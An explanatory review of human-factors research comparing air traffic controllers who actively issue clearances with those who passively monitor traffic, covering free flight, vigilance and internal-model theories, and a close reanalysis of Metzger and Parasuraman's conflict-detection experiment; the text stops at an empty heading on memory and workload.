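# Passive monitoring versus active control in air traffic conflict detection experiments

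## What controllers do and what free flight would have changed

Air traffic controllers keep aircraft apart by telling pilots where to fly. Under active control, the ordinary form of the job, a controller looks for pairs of aircraft that will come too close and gives at least one pilot an instruction that prevents it. Under passive monitoring, the controller watches the traffic and may report what looks dangerous, but does not direct the aircraft. In the mid-1990s, American airlines and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the agency that runs U.S. air traffic control, were planning a system called free flight. Pilots would choose their own routes and, in the fullest version, keep themselves apart, so controllers would spend less time directing and more time watching. Some researchers expected people who only watch to lose track of the traffic, and they tested this with controllers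 in simulators.

The same worry applies to anyone who supervises an automated system. In the National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998), an expert panel argued by analogy that losing authority and information may affect a controller in much the same way whether pilots or machines take over. The experiments support this to very different degrees, depending on what the controller lost in each one.

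### The work in an en route sector

Most of the experiments simulate en route control, which covers flight between the busy areas around airports. This airspace is divided into sectors, and in each sector a single controller, sometimes with a planner's help, is responsible for keeping all the aircraft separated (Hoekstra, 2002, *Free Flight with Airborne Separation Assurance*). A pilot who wants a different altitude or route needs a clearance, which is the controller's instruction or permission to fly a given route, altitude, heading or speed. When an aircraft reaches the edge of the sector, the controller hands it off to the next one, and the pilot reports to the new controller.

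The radar display shows the sector from above. Each aircraft appears as a symbol with a trail of earlier positions, which gives an impression of its direction and speed, and a small block of text that includes its identity and altitude. Because the display shows position graphically but altitude only as a number, controllers have to combine the two in their heads, according to the National Research Council's *Flight to the Future* (1997). Controllers in the 1990s also kept flight strips, slips of paper with each aircraft's flight plan, on which they noted the clearances they had given. Many thought the strips indispensable. *Air Traffic Controllers Operate Successfully Without Flight Progress Strips in Study* (Koenig, 1996) describes simulations in which controllers did about as well without them, though they took longer to grant pilots' requests and called up flight plans on the screen more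 often, apparently because they still relied on the information the strips had provided.

The separation minima are the least distances allowed between two aircraft, usually 5 nautical miles laterally or 1,000 feet vertically. Either is enough. A loss of separation occurs only when two aircraft are inside both limits at once, and a potential conflict is a pair that will get there unless somebody changes course, altitude or speed. (Many authors simply write "conflict" for this.)

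To find a potential conflict, the controller has to project two tracks forward and compare them. Suppose two aircraft are level at 35,000 feet on tracks that cross at right angles, each flying at 480 knots, or 8 nautical miles a minute. One is 40 miles from the crossing point and the other 42. In about five minutes they will pass 1.4 miles apart, well inside the limit. If the second aircraft were 48 miles out, the smallest distance would be 5.7 miles and the controller could leave both alone. For equal speeds and a right-angled crossing, the smallest distance is the difference between the two distances to the crossing point, divided by the square root of 2. With experience, controllers come to recognize a conflicting pair as a familiar kind of event, without calculating the distance. Some experiments also gave them a detection aid, software that makes the projection and raises an alert.

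Altitude changes make the projection harder. If one of the two aircraft is at 31,000 feet and climbing, the projection depends on where it will level off. The radar picture doesn't show that, but a controller who has just cleared the pilot to 33,000 feet knows it.

Fixed airways and early intervention by controllers keep the search for conflicts manageable in the ordinary system. Aircraft on fixed airways can come into conflict only at intersections, during altitude changes and where one overtakes another. Controllers also prevent conflicts long before they would occur. In Hoekstra's example, a controller keeps two aircraft flying in the same direction on the same airway at different altitudes, even if neither would catch up with the other, so that nobody has to keep checking the pair. A passive monitor cannot reduce the work in this way and must keep checking each possible conflict until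 the aircraft have passed.

### The free flight proposal

American airlines had been lobbying for more fuel-efficient routes and fewer delays since deregulation in 1978, according to the FAA's *Advancing Free Flight Through Human Factors* (1995), a report on a workshop of about 70 specialists. The FAA and the industry developed the concept of free flight through RTCA, an advisory body in which companies and government agree on recommendations to the agency. An RTCA select committee defined free flight. RTCA's *Task Force 3 Final Report on Free Flight Implementation* (1995) then set out a plan for introducing it in steps.

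Under the definition, pilots and airlines would have "the freedom to select their path and speed in real time", while still flying under instrument flight rules, the rules that let aircraft fly in poor visibility under a controller's direction. Air traffic control could restrict them for four purposes: to ensure separation, to avoid exceeding an airport's capacity, to prevent unauthorized flight through special-use airspace, and to ensure safety of flight. Any removal of a restriction counted as a move toward free flight, which made the term very broad. It covered both a more direct route that a controller still has to approve and a pilot's own manoeuvre around another aircraft without any communication from the ground. The National Research Council described a continuum from strategic free flight, the free choice of routes, to tactical free flight, the free choice of manoeuvres, which would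 change the controller's work the most.

Free flight would have relied on two zones around every aircraft. The FAA's brochure *Free Flight* describes a small protected zone, which must never meet another aircraft's protected zone, and a larger alert zone, which marks where somebody may have to intervene. Ramon Lopez, who covered the task force for the magazine *Flight International*, explained that pilots could in principle manoeuvre freely until two alert zones touched. A pilot or controller would then decide whether anyone had to change course. The flight plan would still help controllers manage the flow of traffic, but it would no longer be the basis for separating aircraft.

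Sources differ on what free flight would have left for the controller to do. Lopez wrote that controllers would intervene only to prevent accidents. Endsley, Mogford and colleagues (1997), in *Effect of Free Flight Conditions on Controller Performance, Workload, and Situation Awareness*, cite RTCA for a similar role, that of a monitor who acts only on separation problems. Yet the National Research Council read the RTCA documents as leaving ground controllers responsible for separation and overall safety, even in the advanced versions. According to Ballin, Hoekstra and colleagues, in *NASA Langley and NLR Research of Distributed Air/Ground Traffic Management*, the task force's report included both self-separation by crews and ground-based automation and restrictions to resolve conflicts at short range. The General Accounting Office's progress review, *National Airspace System* (1998), described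 controllers as retaining the ultimate decision-making authority.

These accounts are compatible only if the controller has the uncomfortable job of doing little on an ordinary day but still stepping in when pilots cannot sort out a problem themselves. Dekker and Woods, in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, call this controller a manager of exceptions. Hoekstra studied a purer version of free flight, in which only long-term flow management remained on the ground. That version avoids the difficulty because no controller is responsible for separation.

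The monitoring role was still largely a plan while researchers studied it. According to the GAO, the FAA had fully implemented only one of the 35 task force recommendations due by the end of 1997 by September 1998. Some movement towards monitoring seemed possible even without self-separation. *Implications of reduced involvement in en route air traffic control* (1999) ties it to the National Route Program, which only let airlines file and amend more flexible flight plans. But the controllers in the experiments had learned their job under active control and had little practice at monitoring. In the simulation by Endsley and colleagues, they had one training trial in each condition. Poor results in such a study may partly reflect unfamiliarity, and Endsley and colleagues acknowledged that practice might compensate for some of the losses.

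### Activity, authority and intent

"Passive monitoring" can take three things away from a controller, and an experiment may remove one of them or all of them together.

Active control involves issuing clearances, holding separation authority and knowing what aircraft intend to do. To issue a clearance, a controller has to pick an aircraft, choose a manoeuvre, say it, listen to the pilot's readback and later check that the aircraft has complied. These steps direct the controller's attention to particular aircraft. Separation authority is the right and duty to decide how aircraft are kept apart. A controller who can veto a pilot's manoeuvre has a share of this authority even when no veto is necessary. Intent is what an aircraft is going to do next, as far as the controller can know it. Controllers know much of this because they assigned it, but they could also get it from a flight plan, a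 radio call or a data link.

The National Research Council set out a range of possible arrangements between pilots and controllers. In the most conservative, pilots request every deviation and controllers approve it, much as they do now. In a looser one, pilots announce a manoeuvre and carry it out unless the controller objects. In the loosest, pilots manoeuvre as they choose and the controller is a passive monitor until there is danger. The table adds an arrangement suited to a laboratory, in which one person directs the traffic and another watches.

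| Arrangement | Clearances from this controller | Who decides on a manoeuvre | Knowledge of intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot requests, controller approves | Yes | Controller | Good |
| Pilot announces, controller may object | Few | Pilot, subject to veto | Good, if the call comes in time |
| Pilot manoeuvres without notice | Only in an emergency | Pilot | Poor |
| Controller watches traffic that someone else directs | None | The other person | Depends on whether the watcher sees the plans and hears the radio |

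Endsley and colleagues built their simulation as a series of such steps. In the first condition, aircraft flew normal airways. In the second, they flew direct routes and deviated only after a clearance. In the third, pilots decided on deviations themselves but told the controller, and in the fourth they deviated without telling the controller. Comparing the last two conditions isolates the effect of announcing intent quite well. The comparison between the second and third is less clean, because controllers who lose the authority to approve deviations also stop issuing clearances for them. Controllers still had to provide separation in every condition, so the study does not test pure monitoring.

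The remedy depends on why controllers miss conflicts. If they cannot tell where an aircraft will level off, a display of pilots' plans might solve the problem, and a controller with full authority would struggle just as much without that information. If merely watching weakens their understanding of the traffic, more information may help very little. When a study removes controllers' activity, authority and knowledge of pilots' intent together, worse detection could have either cause, however large the effect.

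### Measures of workload, awareness and detection

Mental workload is how much of a person's capacity a task takes. The experimenters mostly measured it by asking participants to rate it. The NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX) is a questionnaire that participants fill in after a run to rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance. With the Air Traffic Workload Input Technique (ATWIT), participants give a single rating at a time during the run; Endsley and colleagues collected one every five minutes. The two measures can disagree without either being wrong, because ATWIT is more likely to capture a brief peak, if a rating happens to fall on it, while a NASA-TLX score depends on what the controller remembers of the whole run.

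Situation awareness is knowing what is in the traffic picture, what it means and what will happen next. In the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), the experimenter freezes the simulation at unpredictable moments and the controller answers questions from memory. Endsley's team stopped each scenario at four random times and asked about details such as each aircraft's location, its callsign, the sector it would enter next and whether it was complying with its clearance. In the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), the traffic keeps running and the display stays visible while the experimenter asks a question and times the answer. Someone who does not remember an altitude but knows exactly where to find it will do badly on SAGAT and well on SPAM. Whether that person lacks awareness depends on whether awareness requires memory, and a controller at work does have the display.

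To measure detection, experimenters script potential conflicts into the traffic. The miss rate is the share of these conflicts that a controller never reports. A false report names a pair of aircraft that would have stayed apart. Misses and false reports have to be considered together, because a controller could avoid every miss by reporting all pairs that look at all close, which takes very little skill.

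Advance notification time is the scripted time of the loss of separation minus the time of the controller's report, so a larger number means an earlier report, which is better. If the script puts the loss of separation at minute 12 and the controller reports it at minute 8, the notice is four minutes, or 240 seconds. At 480 knots, an aircraft flies 8 nautical miles a minute. Two aircraft heading straight at each other at that speed are 69 nautical miles apart four minutes before they lose separation and 21 nautical miles apart one minute before, which leaves far less room for a gentle turn.

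Active control complicates this measure. A controller who turns an aircraft early, perhaps for an unrelated reason, may prevent the scripted event, leaving nothing to report. The experimenter has to decide in advance whether an early clearance counts as a detection. The fairness of any comparison with passive monitors, who cannot change the traffic, depends on that decision.

A missed event has no notification time, so an average can include only the events that the controller reported. In a set of ten scripted events, one controller might report eight of them 240 seconds before the loss of separation and the two hardest 60 seconds before, for an average of 204 seconds. Another might report the same eight at 240 seconds and miss the two hardest. The second controller's average is 240 seconds, which looks better, although two pairs of aircraft lost separation without a report. Entering the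 misses as zero would lower that average to 192 seconds, but it would also treat an event nobody noticed as one reported at the moment of the loss.

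## Theories of why watching may differ from controlling, and laboratory tests of them

Three theories predict that controllers who only watch will miss more potential conflicts, or report them later, than controllers who issue clearances. They concern memory, sustained attention, and the controller's internal model of the traffic. A fourth theory predicts the opposite, because issuing clearances takes up mental capacity that a controller who only watches could use to look for conflicts. Most of the early evidence comes from people who followed a moving target on a screen or flew a simulated landing, so how well it applies to air traffic control depends on how similar the tasks are.

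### The four theories

An internal model is a person's expectation of what a system will do after a given input. Wickens and Kessel (1977), in *The Effects of Participatory Mode and Task Workload on the Detection of Dynamic System Failures*, used the idea to explain how people notice that a machine has started to behave differently. In their account, people compare what the machine is doing with what it normally does, and evidence of a mismatch builds up until it seems strong enough to report. People who control a machine know their own inputs and see its responses, so their expectations should be more precise and they should notice small departures more easily. Kessel and Wickens, in *The Internal Model*, add that someone controlling a machine can test a suspicion by making an input and watching the response.

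An air traffic controller who tells a pilot to descend likewise expects the altitude on the display to start falling, and may notice quickly if it doesn't. But two aircraft can be in conflict while both do what their pilots intend. Detecting such a conflict depends on knowing the pilots' intentions, which a monitor can know too. Wickens and Kessel expected extra tasks to hurt monitors more than active controllers, because active controllers protect the information they need for their main task and can also use it for detection.

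The theory about memory rests on the generation effect. Norman Slamecka and Peter Graf (1978), in *The Generation Effect*, gave people pairs of related words. Participants sometimes read both words, such as "rapid" and "fast", and sometimes saw "rapid" and the letter f and had to produce the second word. They remembered the words they had produced better than those they had read. In 1988 V. David Hopkin, a British psychologist who specialized in air traffic control, extended this to controllers, hypothesizing that they remember an aircraft better when they work out its clearance, speak it and write it down than when somebody else makes the decision.

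If Hopkin was right, controllers should also have better memory for aircraft they have turned or climbed than for those they have left alone, even within a single run. Experiments that removed flight strips tested a related part of his idea, the value of writing things down. But better memory may not improve detection, because the positions and altitudes stay on the display.

The vigilance decrement is the decline in detection over time as a person watches for rare events. The National Research Council listed detecting unexpected, infrequent events and projecting complex flight paths among controllers' weaknesses. Issuing clearances interrupts an active controller's watch, so a monitor should start out detecting conflicts about as well but fall behind later. Heavier traffic could help or hurt, since a busy display is less monotonous but takes longer to search. Frequent conflicts should help.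 Gawron (2019) notes in *Is Something Wrong?*, a review of research on failure detection, that people in vigilance experiments detected more when signals came often, lasted longer or were more intense.

The spare-capacity theory assumes that a person can do only so much at once. Wickens and Kessel cite earlier research in which tasks that required people to choose and carry out responses took more attention than purely perceptual ones. An active controller busy with a clearance may neglect the rest of the sector. The monitor's advantage should be greatest in heavy traffic, when the active controller has the least capacity left.

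There are two reasons to doubt that monitors have so much to spare. Endsley's presentation to the Royal Aeronautical Society, *Flight Crews & Modern Aircraft*, cites work by Warm and colleagues (1994) in which people reported a high workload while monitoring. According to Wickens and Kessel, when people do two tasks together, the more demanding one tends to take attention from the easier one, so a monitor with other duties could lose the advantage.

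### Detecting a change in a tracking task

In a tracking task, a person uses a hand control to keep a marker on a target. Laurence Young (1969), in *On Adaptive Manual Control*, described an experiment in which the control sometimes began to respond differently and participants had to report the change. Some participants controlled the marker, and others monitored an active controller's display. According to Wickens and Kessel, the monitors took two to five times as long to notice the change. But in Arye Ephrath's (1975) experiment with a simulated landing, the monitors did better. Wickens and Kessel wanted to find out whether workload explained the conflicting results.

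Their participants were five students in a basic flying course. A target moved across a small screen, and the participant used a stick to make a cursor follow it while a random disturbance pushed the cursor around. The cursor's response to the stick had two parts:

cursor speed = (1 − *a*) × current stick position + *a* × accumulated stick position

Normally *a* was 0.3, so the cursor's speed depended mostly on where the stick was at that moment. At unpredictable times the computer raised *a* to 0.9. The cursor then responded mostly to how far and how long the participant had already pushed the stick, which made it sluggish to start and hard to stop. Participants pulled a trigger when they noticed the change. If they didn't pull it within six seconds, the computer restored the normal setting and the experimenters counted a miss.

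Every participant both controlled and monitored. When they monitored, an autopilot moved the cursor, set to make errors about as large as the participant's own. In some trials, participants also had to keep a second, unstable cursor centred with the other hand, at one of two levels of difficulty.

Participants noticed changes considerably faster when they were controlling. The individual results show a larger difference in misses than Wickens and Kessel imply when they describe participants as only slightly less accurate while controlling. The table gives the average share of changes that the five participants detected.

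| Second task | Controlling | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 69% |
| Easy | 40% | 64% |
| Difficult | 35% | 52% |

The accuracy measure behind the paper's description combines detections with false reports. Monitors made slightly more false reports. Without a second task, they reported a change in 14% of the six-second intervals that had none, against 12% for controllers. That difference is small compared with how many more changes they detected. The six-second limit can't explain the monitors' lead, because a time limit penalizes the slower group. If a miss is worse than a late report, the monitors did better in this experiment, though with only five participants the size of the difference is uncertain.

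A likely reason is that controllers adapted to the new response. After a change, the tracking error grew less when a person was controlling than when the autopilot was, so the change was less visible on the screen. Wickens and Kessel mention earlier observations of people who adapted without noticing the change.

The second task made detection worse in both roles. It did not reduce the controllers' speed advantage, which it should have if workload alone decided which role was better. Wickens and Kessel suggested that moving the stick and noticing a change draw on partly separate capacities. A later experiment they published in 1980 supports this. According to Gawron, monitors became worse at detection when they also did mental arithmetic, but not when they did a second tracking task. The second tracking task did impair controllers.

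Unlike the tracking tasks, much of active air traffic control consists of planning and talking, which seem more likely than hand movements to compete with the search for conflicts. The tracking experiments may therefore underestimate how much active control interferes with detection in a busy sector.

### What carries over from one role to the other

Wickens and Kessel attributed the controllers' speed to proprioception, the sense of one's own movements. After a change, controllers began to move the stick faster before they reported anything, so they could feel evidence that the monitors did not have. They also made many of their detections in the first second or two, when this evidence was fresh. Gawron reports that Kessel and Wickens tested the explanation directly by comparing a stick that had 520 grams of resistance with one that had none, and that removing the resistance did not make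 detection worse. This result does not support the explanation, but it does not rule it out either, because people can still feel where their hand is without resistance.

The advantage of controlling would have little relevance to people who direct aircraft by radio if it came entirely from the feel of the stick. Kessel and Wickens tested whether people who control a system also learn something about it. They divided eighteen students into three groups. One group controlled for three days and then monitored for three, another monitored first and then controlled, and the third monitored throughout. The first day of each three-day period was for training.

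This time controllers were faster and more accurate. Kessel and Wickens combined speed and accuracy into one score, ten times an accuracy index minus the response time in seconds. The difference between the roles on this score was about five times as large as in the experiment with five participants. Monitors did about as well as before, but controllers did better. They suspected that people who alternated between the roles had relied too much on visual cues while controlling, because they used those cues while monitoring. If so, having each person take both roles can make the difference between the roles look too small.

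Students who had first controlled the cursor became better monitors than those who began by monitoring, even though they could no longer feel the stick. The group that monitored throughout started the second period with no benefit from its first three days. Moving from monitoring to control brought at most a small advantage, which disappeared after a day. *The Transfer of Failure-Detection Skills between Monitoring and Controlling Dynamic Systems* (Kessel and Wickens, 1982) reports the same asymmetry.

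This is good evidence for the internal-model theory, because something the former controllers had learned must have helped them. If professional controllers' knowledge from active control carries over in the same way, experiments with them may underestimate the difficulties of people who have only ever monitored. The transfer study doesn't show how long the benefit would last, since its participants monitored for only three days after they stopped controlling.

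### When monitors did better

Ephrath and Young (1981), in *Monitoring vs. Man-in-the-Loop Detection of Aircraft Control Failures*, found that detection was better with active control in simple tracking tasks but better with passive monitoring in a simulated cockpit. In a tracking experiment that closely resembles Young's earlier one, active controllers noticed a change in about a second and passive monitors took three to five times as long. A third group, the "inactive controllers", moved a stick they believed was working but saw a replay of someone else's errors. They took about 50 percent longer than the active controllers.

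That result suggests that being busy with the task helps even without real control. But in another tracking experiment, participants controlled the display until it switched to a recording two seconds before the change. Most detections then took three to five seconds, about the same as when participants only watched. With real control, they usually needed less than a second. The benefit of activity alone is therefore doubtful, but detection was fastest with real control in both experiments.

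The cockpit results come from an experiment that Ephrath and Renwick Curry first published in 1977. Fifteen professional pilots made simulated instrument approaches with no outside view. The pilot controlled the aircraft's lateral path, its vertical path, both or neither, and the autopilot handled the rest. In some approaches the guidance failed and slowly led the aircraft off course. The error reached about 1.25 degrees after 100 seconds in a lateral failure and about 0.35 degrees after 30 seconds in a vertical one.

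Pilots took longer to notice a failure in a direction they were controlling themselves than in one the autopilot was controlling. They also missed some failures when they were in control, but none when the autopilot was. Both results favour monitoring over controlling. Unlike most of the tracking experiments, this one used professionals in a realistic task.

Workload explains part of the result. Wickens and Kessel report that Ephrath attributed the monitors' advantage in his 1975 experiment largely to the extra work of controlling. (Gawron writes that workload in the 1977 experiment rose with automation, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation and may be an error.) Turbulence made the pilots' work harder and also slowed detection. But detection time did not rise steadily with workload, and Ephrath and Curry concluded that a pilot's role had a separate effect.

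The kind of feedback may account for much of the rest. In the tracking tasks, a change altered how the cursor responded to the participant's hand, so participants could test for it by controlling the cursor. In the simulated landing, the aircraft still responded normally to the controls, but the guidance was wrong. Pilots who flew manually followed a flight director, an instrument that shows which way to steer, and they could follow it perfectly and still drift off course. Other instruments showed the error, but these pilots had less time to look at them.

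William Rouse proposed a similar reconciliation in 1981. According to Gawron, he argued that controlling helps people detect failures if the control task provides useful cues and leaves them enough capacity to use those cues, and that otherwise it just adds work. This fits the tracking and landing results well, but Rouse knew those results when he proposed it, so they are not an independent test.

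By this reasoning, the effect of a controller's role should depend on the type of event. An aircraft that fails to follow a clearance resembles a change in the tracking task, because the controller has asked for a particular response and can see that the aircraft has not made it. A slowly developing conflict between two aircraft that the controller has not spoken to for several minutes is more like the failed guidance, because clearing other aircraft provides no evidence of the conflict and takes time away from searching for it. An experiment that scripts only one of these events could favour either role, depending on which event it uses.

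### Long watches and sudden takeovers

The tracking experiments were poor tests of vigilance because something changed about every thirty seconds and trials lasted only two and a half minutes. Richard Thackray and Mark Touchstone (1989), researchers at the FAA, simulated a controller's watch more closely by having people without air traffic experience monitor a simulated radar display for two hours. Over time, participants became worse at detecting possible conflicts between aircraft at the same altitude.

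This is a vigilance decrement in a task similar to passive air traffic monitoring, but no comparison group issued clearances to the same traffic. Active controllers may also tire over two hours. The vigilance theory holds only if monitors decline faster than controllers, which only an experiment with both roles can test.

Monitoring can also fail when people are busy with other work and not bored. Gawron describes an experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and colleagues (1996) in which participants did a tracking task and managed fuel while they either looked after an aircraft's engines manually or monitored an automated system that did so. Participants detected 70 percent of engine malfunctions when working manually and fewer than 40 percent when monitoring the automated system. Pilots did better but still detected fewer than 60 percent under automation.

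The spare-capacity theory predicts the opposite, since automation left participants with less to do. They may have used the spare time for their other tasks because they trusted the system. In another of the group's experiments, people detected fewer automation failures when the automation was more reliable. A controller who trusts pilots to separate themselves might likewise search less for conflicts, but that depends on how often the pilots fail and what else the controller has to do.

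The out-of-the-loop problem includes slow takeover from automation as well as poor detection. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) had participants make navigation decisions on a simulated car journey. Some decided for themselves, and others had an expert system that gave advice or, at the highest level of automation, made the decisions. When the system stopped working, participants who had relied on full automation took longer over their next decision than those who had worked manually. They also understood the situation less well, though they could report the basic facts about as accurately. The loss was smaller when the system had left participants part of the decision.

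Endsley and Kiris attributed this mainly to a change from active to passive processing, in which people take in information but do less with it. In her presentation, Endsley lists this as one cause of lost situation awareness, along with changed feedback, poor vigilance and too much trust. Active processing may help a controller understand traffic better than a passive monitor who sees the same information. But the car experiment measured how quickly people made a decision once they knew one was needed, and a passive monitor must first notice the conflict.

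Making one's own decisions may not be enough protection either. Endsley also reports results for ten levels of automation, from manual control to full automation. People recovered most slowly from a failure when they could line up tasks in advance for the computer to carry out. They had chosen the tasks but were no longer involved while the computer did them. Later reviews pooled experiments that differed in how much of a task the automation performed.

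### Predictions for air traffic control

More than one of these theories could be true. A monitor could have more time to search and still be worse at recognizing a conflict, and the two effects might cancel out in moderate traffic. The predictions about traffic load are less certain than those about role, because both controllers and monitors have to search more when there are more aircraft. The table gives the most direct application of each theory to conflict detection.

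| Theory | Effect of role | Effect of traffic load | Effect of time on watch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal model | Active controllers detect more, especially when an aircraft does not respond as expected | Their advantage grows if extra work hurts monitors more | Experienced controllers may monitor well at first and lose the benefit later |
| Generation effect | Active controllers better remember the aircraft they have cleared; detection improves only if it depends on memory | Their advantage may grow as searching the display takes longer | No clear prediction |
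| Vigilance decrement | Little difference at first, then an advantage for active controllers | Uncertain: busy traffic is less monotonous but harder to search | Monitors decline faster |
| Spare capacity | Monitors detect more | Monitors' advantage grows | No change unless active controllers tire sooner |

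## The direct test of conflict detection by Metzger and Parasuraman

Ulla Metzger and Raja Parasuraman (2001), in *The Role of the Air Traffic Controller in Future Air Traffic Management*, compared active control with passive monitoring using professional controllers and simulated free-flight traffic. When traffic load was high, controllers reported potential conflicts almost two minutes later when monitoring than when in control, but they did not clearly miss more conflicts. Metzger and Parasuraman recommended that future systems leave separation authority with controllers. *Active Control versus Passive Monitoring in Air Traffic Control* (2026), a secondary summary of the paper, gives the design details and main figures.

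### The same conflicts in both roles

The medium-fidelity simulator reproduced the main features of the job but not a whole control room. The experiment varied the controller's role and the traffic load, with two levels of each, and every controller worked in all four combinations. This within-subject design compares each controller with themselves, so one who is slow at everything doesn't make either role look worse. But it may also make the difference between the roles look too small, as Kessel and Wickens suspected of their first experiment.

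Moderate traffic averaged 11 aircraft and high traffic 17. A conflict involves a pair of aircraft, so the number of pairs to check grows faster than the number of aircraft. Eleven aircraft form 55 pairs and 17 form 136, about two and a half times as many. Controllers can dismiss many pairs at a glance, such as two aircraft flying level at different altitudes. But in free-flight traffic they can no longer concentrate on the places where fixed airways cross.

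Metzger and Parasuraman used the same scenario for both roles at each traffic load. They rotated the sector boundaries, routes, call signs and waypoints (the named points along a route) between roles so that controllers would be less likely to recognize a conflict they had already seen. Rotating a map a quarter turn clockwise, for example, changes how it looks but keeps every angle, distance and time the same. Two aircraft that converged from the west and the south now converge from the north and the west, and they still lose separation at the same minute. A difference between the roles therefore can't be due to one role having harder conflicts.

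The traffic was the same only at the start of a run, though, because an active controller's clearances could prevent scripted conflicts or create new ones.

### Two ways of reporting a conflict

An active controller who found a potential conflict also had to resolve it by issuing a clearance. A passive monitor only clicked a button to acknowledge it and left the aircraft alone, as a controller would under mature free flight.

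Metzger and Parasuraman measured the miss rate and the advance notification time. They also measured how controllers accepted aircraft and handed them off, how well they remembered where aircraft were, and their mental workload. They assessed workload with both the NASA-TLX questionnaire and objective measures.

Comparing how early controllers detect conflicts in each role is fair only if detection is measured the same way in both. If the clock stops for an active controller when the pilot receives a clearance, the measured time also includes choosing an aircraft, deciding on a manoeuvre and beginning to speak. Active controllers then appear slower to detect conflicts than they were, and the measurement understates how far monitors lag behind them. This problem disappears if the controller marks the conflict before resolving it.

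An active controller also has a reason to act early, because a small turn is then enough and the controller can stop watching the pair. A monitor gains nothing by clicking early and may prefer to wait until the conflict is certain. Some of the measured delay could therefore be hesitation after the monitor has noticed the pair.

### Eighteen controllers or fourteen

Metzger and Parasuraman mention 18 controllers in their abstract, but *Active Control versus Passive Monitoring in Air Traffic Control* gives the number as 14. The percentages of missed conflicts suggest that some controllers dropped out of the analysis. Controllers missed 65.18 percent of potential conflicts in high traffic and 14.73 percent in moderate traffic. To two decimal places, these match 146 and 33 out of 224, which is 14 times 16. Fourteen controllers could therefore have faced 16 conflicts each at each traffic load,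 or eight per run.

Eighteen controllers could not have produced the 65.18 percent if each faced the same number of conflicts, for any number up to at least 30 per traffic load. But 16 controllers with 14 conflicts each could also have produced it. The scores for remembered altitudes, 16.67 and 6.25 percent, fit 16 or 18 controllers more easily than 14, so the number of controllers may have varied between measures. This arithmetic assumes that the percentages are simple shares of all scripted conflicts, and it can't show why anyone dropped out.

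The reason for the exclusions matters because exclusions can bias a result. Losing four people to a simulator fault would do little harm beyond shrinking the sample. But if the four had reported no conflicts in one condition, leaving them out would make controllers' performance in that condition look better than it was.

### Later reports, but no proven rise in misses

Controllers gave an average of 250.85 seconds of notice of conflicts under active control and 197.12 seconds under passive monitoring, a difference of 53.73 seconds. They also gave more notice in moderate traffic than in high traffic. The delay under monitoring occurred in high traffic, where controllers reported conflicts 117.51 seconds later than under active control. In moderate traffic, monitoring did not delay their reports.

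These figures also yield an estimate of the difference in moderate traffic. If both traffic loads count equally in each role's average, the overall delay is the mean of the delays at the two loads:

(delay in moderate traffic + 117.51) / 2 = 53.73

If the two traffic levels are weighted equally, the delay in moderate traffic is 2 × 53.73 − 117.51, or about −10 seconds, meaning that monitors reported conflicts about 10 seconds earlier. Equal weights are usual when each controller contributes one average per condition. If every reported conflict counted equally instead, moderate traffic would weigh more, because controllers reported far more conflicts there. Assuming similar miss rates in both roles, monitors would then be about 28 seconds later in moderate traffic. It is therefore uncertain whether monitors were earlier or later in moderate traffic, but either difference is small compared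 with the one in high traffic.

| Traffic load | Monitors' average delay | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 53.73 s | Reported averages for the two roles |
| High | 117.51 s | Reported difference |
| Moderate | About −10 s (monitors earlier) | Calculated with equal weights |

Controllers gave less notice in high traffic than in moderate traffic, so with equal weights, the high-traffic average can't have been more than about 283 seconds for active controllers and 165 seconds for monitors.

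If two aircraft are heading straight at each other, each flying at 480 knots, an active controller who reacts 240 seconds before the loss of separation can keep them 5 miles apart by turning one of them a little more than 8 degrees. A monitor who reacts 117.51 seconds later would need a turn of about 15 degrees. These figures ignore the time an aircraft takes to turn. Both turns are easy, but the monitor has only about half as much time to deal with a misheard instruction or a pilot who turns the wrong way, and would first have to take over the traffic.

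*Active Control versus Passive Monitoring in Air Traffic Control* also says that monitors took almost twice as long to detect a conflict in high traffic. That ratio depends on when timing starts. For example, an active controller might report a conflict 240 seconds before the loss of separation, and a monitor 117.51 seconds later. If the aircraft pair became visible 360 seconds before the loss of separation, the controller took two minutes and the monitor nearly four, almost twice as long. If the pair became visible 600 seconds before, they took six minutes and nearly eight, a difference of only about a third. The delay in seconds is the safer figure because it doesn't depend on when timing starts.

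The miss rate rose by about 50 percentage points from moderate to high traffic and also depended on the type of event, but the controller's role had no significant effect on it. Metzger and Parasuraman write in their abstract that high traffic and passive control both degraded conflict detection. For passive control, the experiment shows only that monitors detected conflicts later, not that they missed more.

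The experiment also does not show that the miss rates were equal. If 14 controllers faced eight conflicts per run, each role's miss rate in high traffic rests on 112 conflicts. If those conflicts are treated as independent events, the difference between the roles has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way. The experiment could easily have failed to detect a true difference of five or even ten points. The miss rates are also hard to interpret without a count of false reports.

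### The conflicts that nobody reported

In high traffic, controllers reported only 34.82 percent of the potential conflicts. Since missed conflicts have no notification time, the delay of 117.51 seconds is based on only about a third of the events. Based on the count of 224 potential conflicts, controllers made 78 reports across both roles, or fewer than three per run. Some controllers may have had only one or two reports in a run to average, and some may have had none.

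Selecting events in this way can create a difference in average advance notice even when neither role detects conflicts faster. Suppose controllers in both roles report easy conflicts 300 seconds ahead and hard ones 100 seconds ahead. If four-fifths of the conflicts reported under active control are easy, the average notice is 260 seconds. If only one-fifth of those reported under monitoring are easy, the average is 140 seconds. This 120-second difference is close to what Metzger and Parasuraman found, and it could arise even if the miss rates were identical.

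This example is extreme, because monitors would have to overlook many easy conflicts while finding hard ones that active controllers overlook. A milder version of the same bias could still account for part of the delay, especially since the type of event affected the miss rate. But if monitors missed the conflicts they would otherwise have reported last, those misses improved their average, and the true delay from monitoring is longer than 117.51 seconds.

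A fairer measure would include every scripted conflict. An experimenter could compare the share of all conflicts that controllers reported at least two minutes before the loss of separation, counting every miss as a failure. Another option is survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial, so their survival times are known only to exceed a certain length. A missed conflict is similar, because detecting it would have taken longer than the time available.

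The crudest correction is to count every missed conflict as zero seconds of notice. If both roles had the same miss rate in high traffic, the average delay would then shrink from 117.51 to about 41 seconds. This is hardly a better estimate, but it shows how much the published delay depends on excluding missed conflicts, which made up most of the potential conflicts in high traffic.

### Memory and workload

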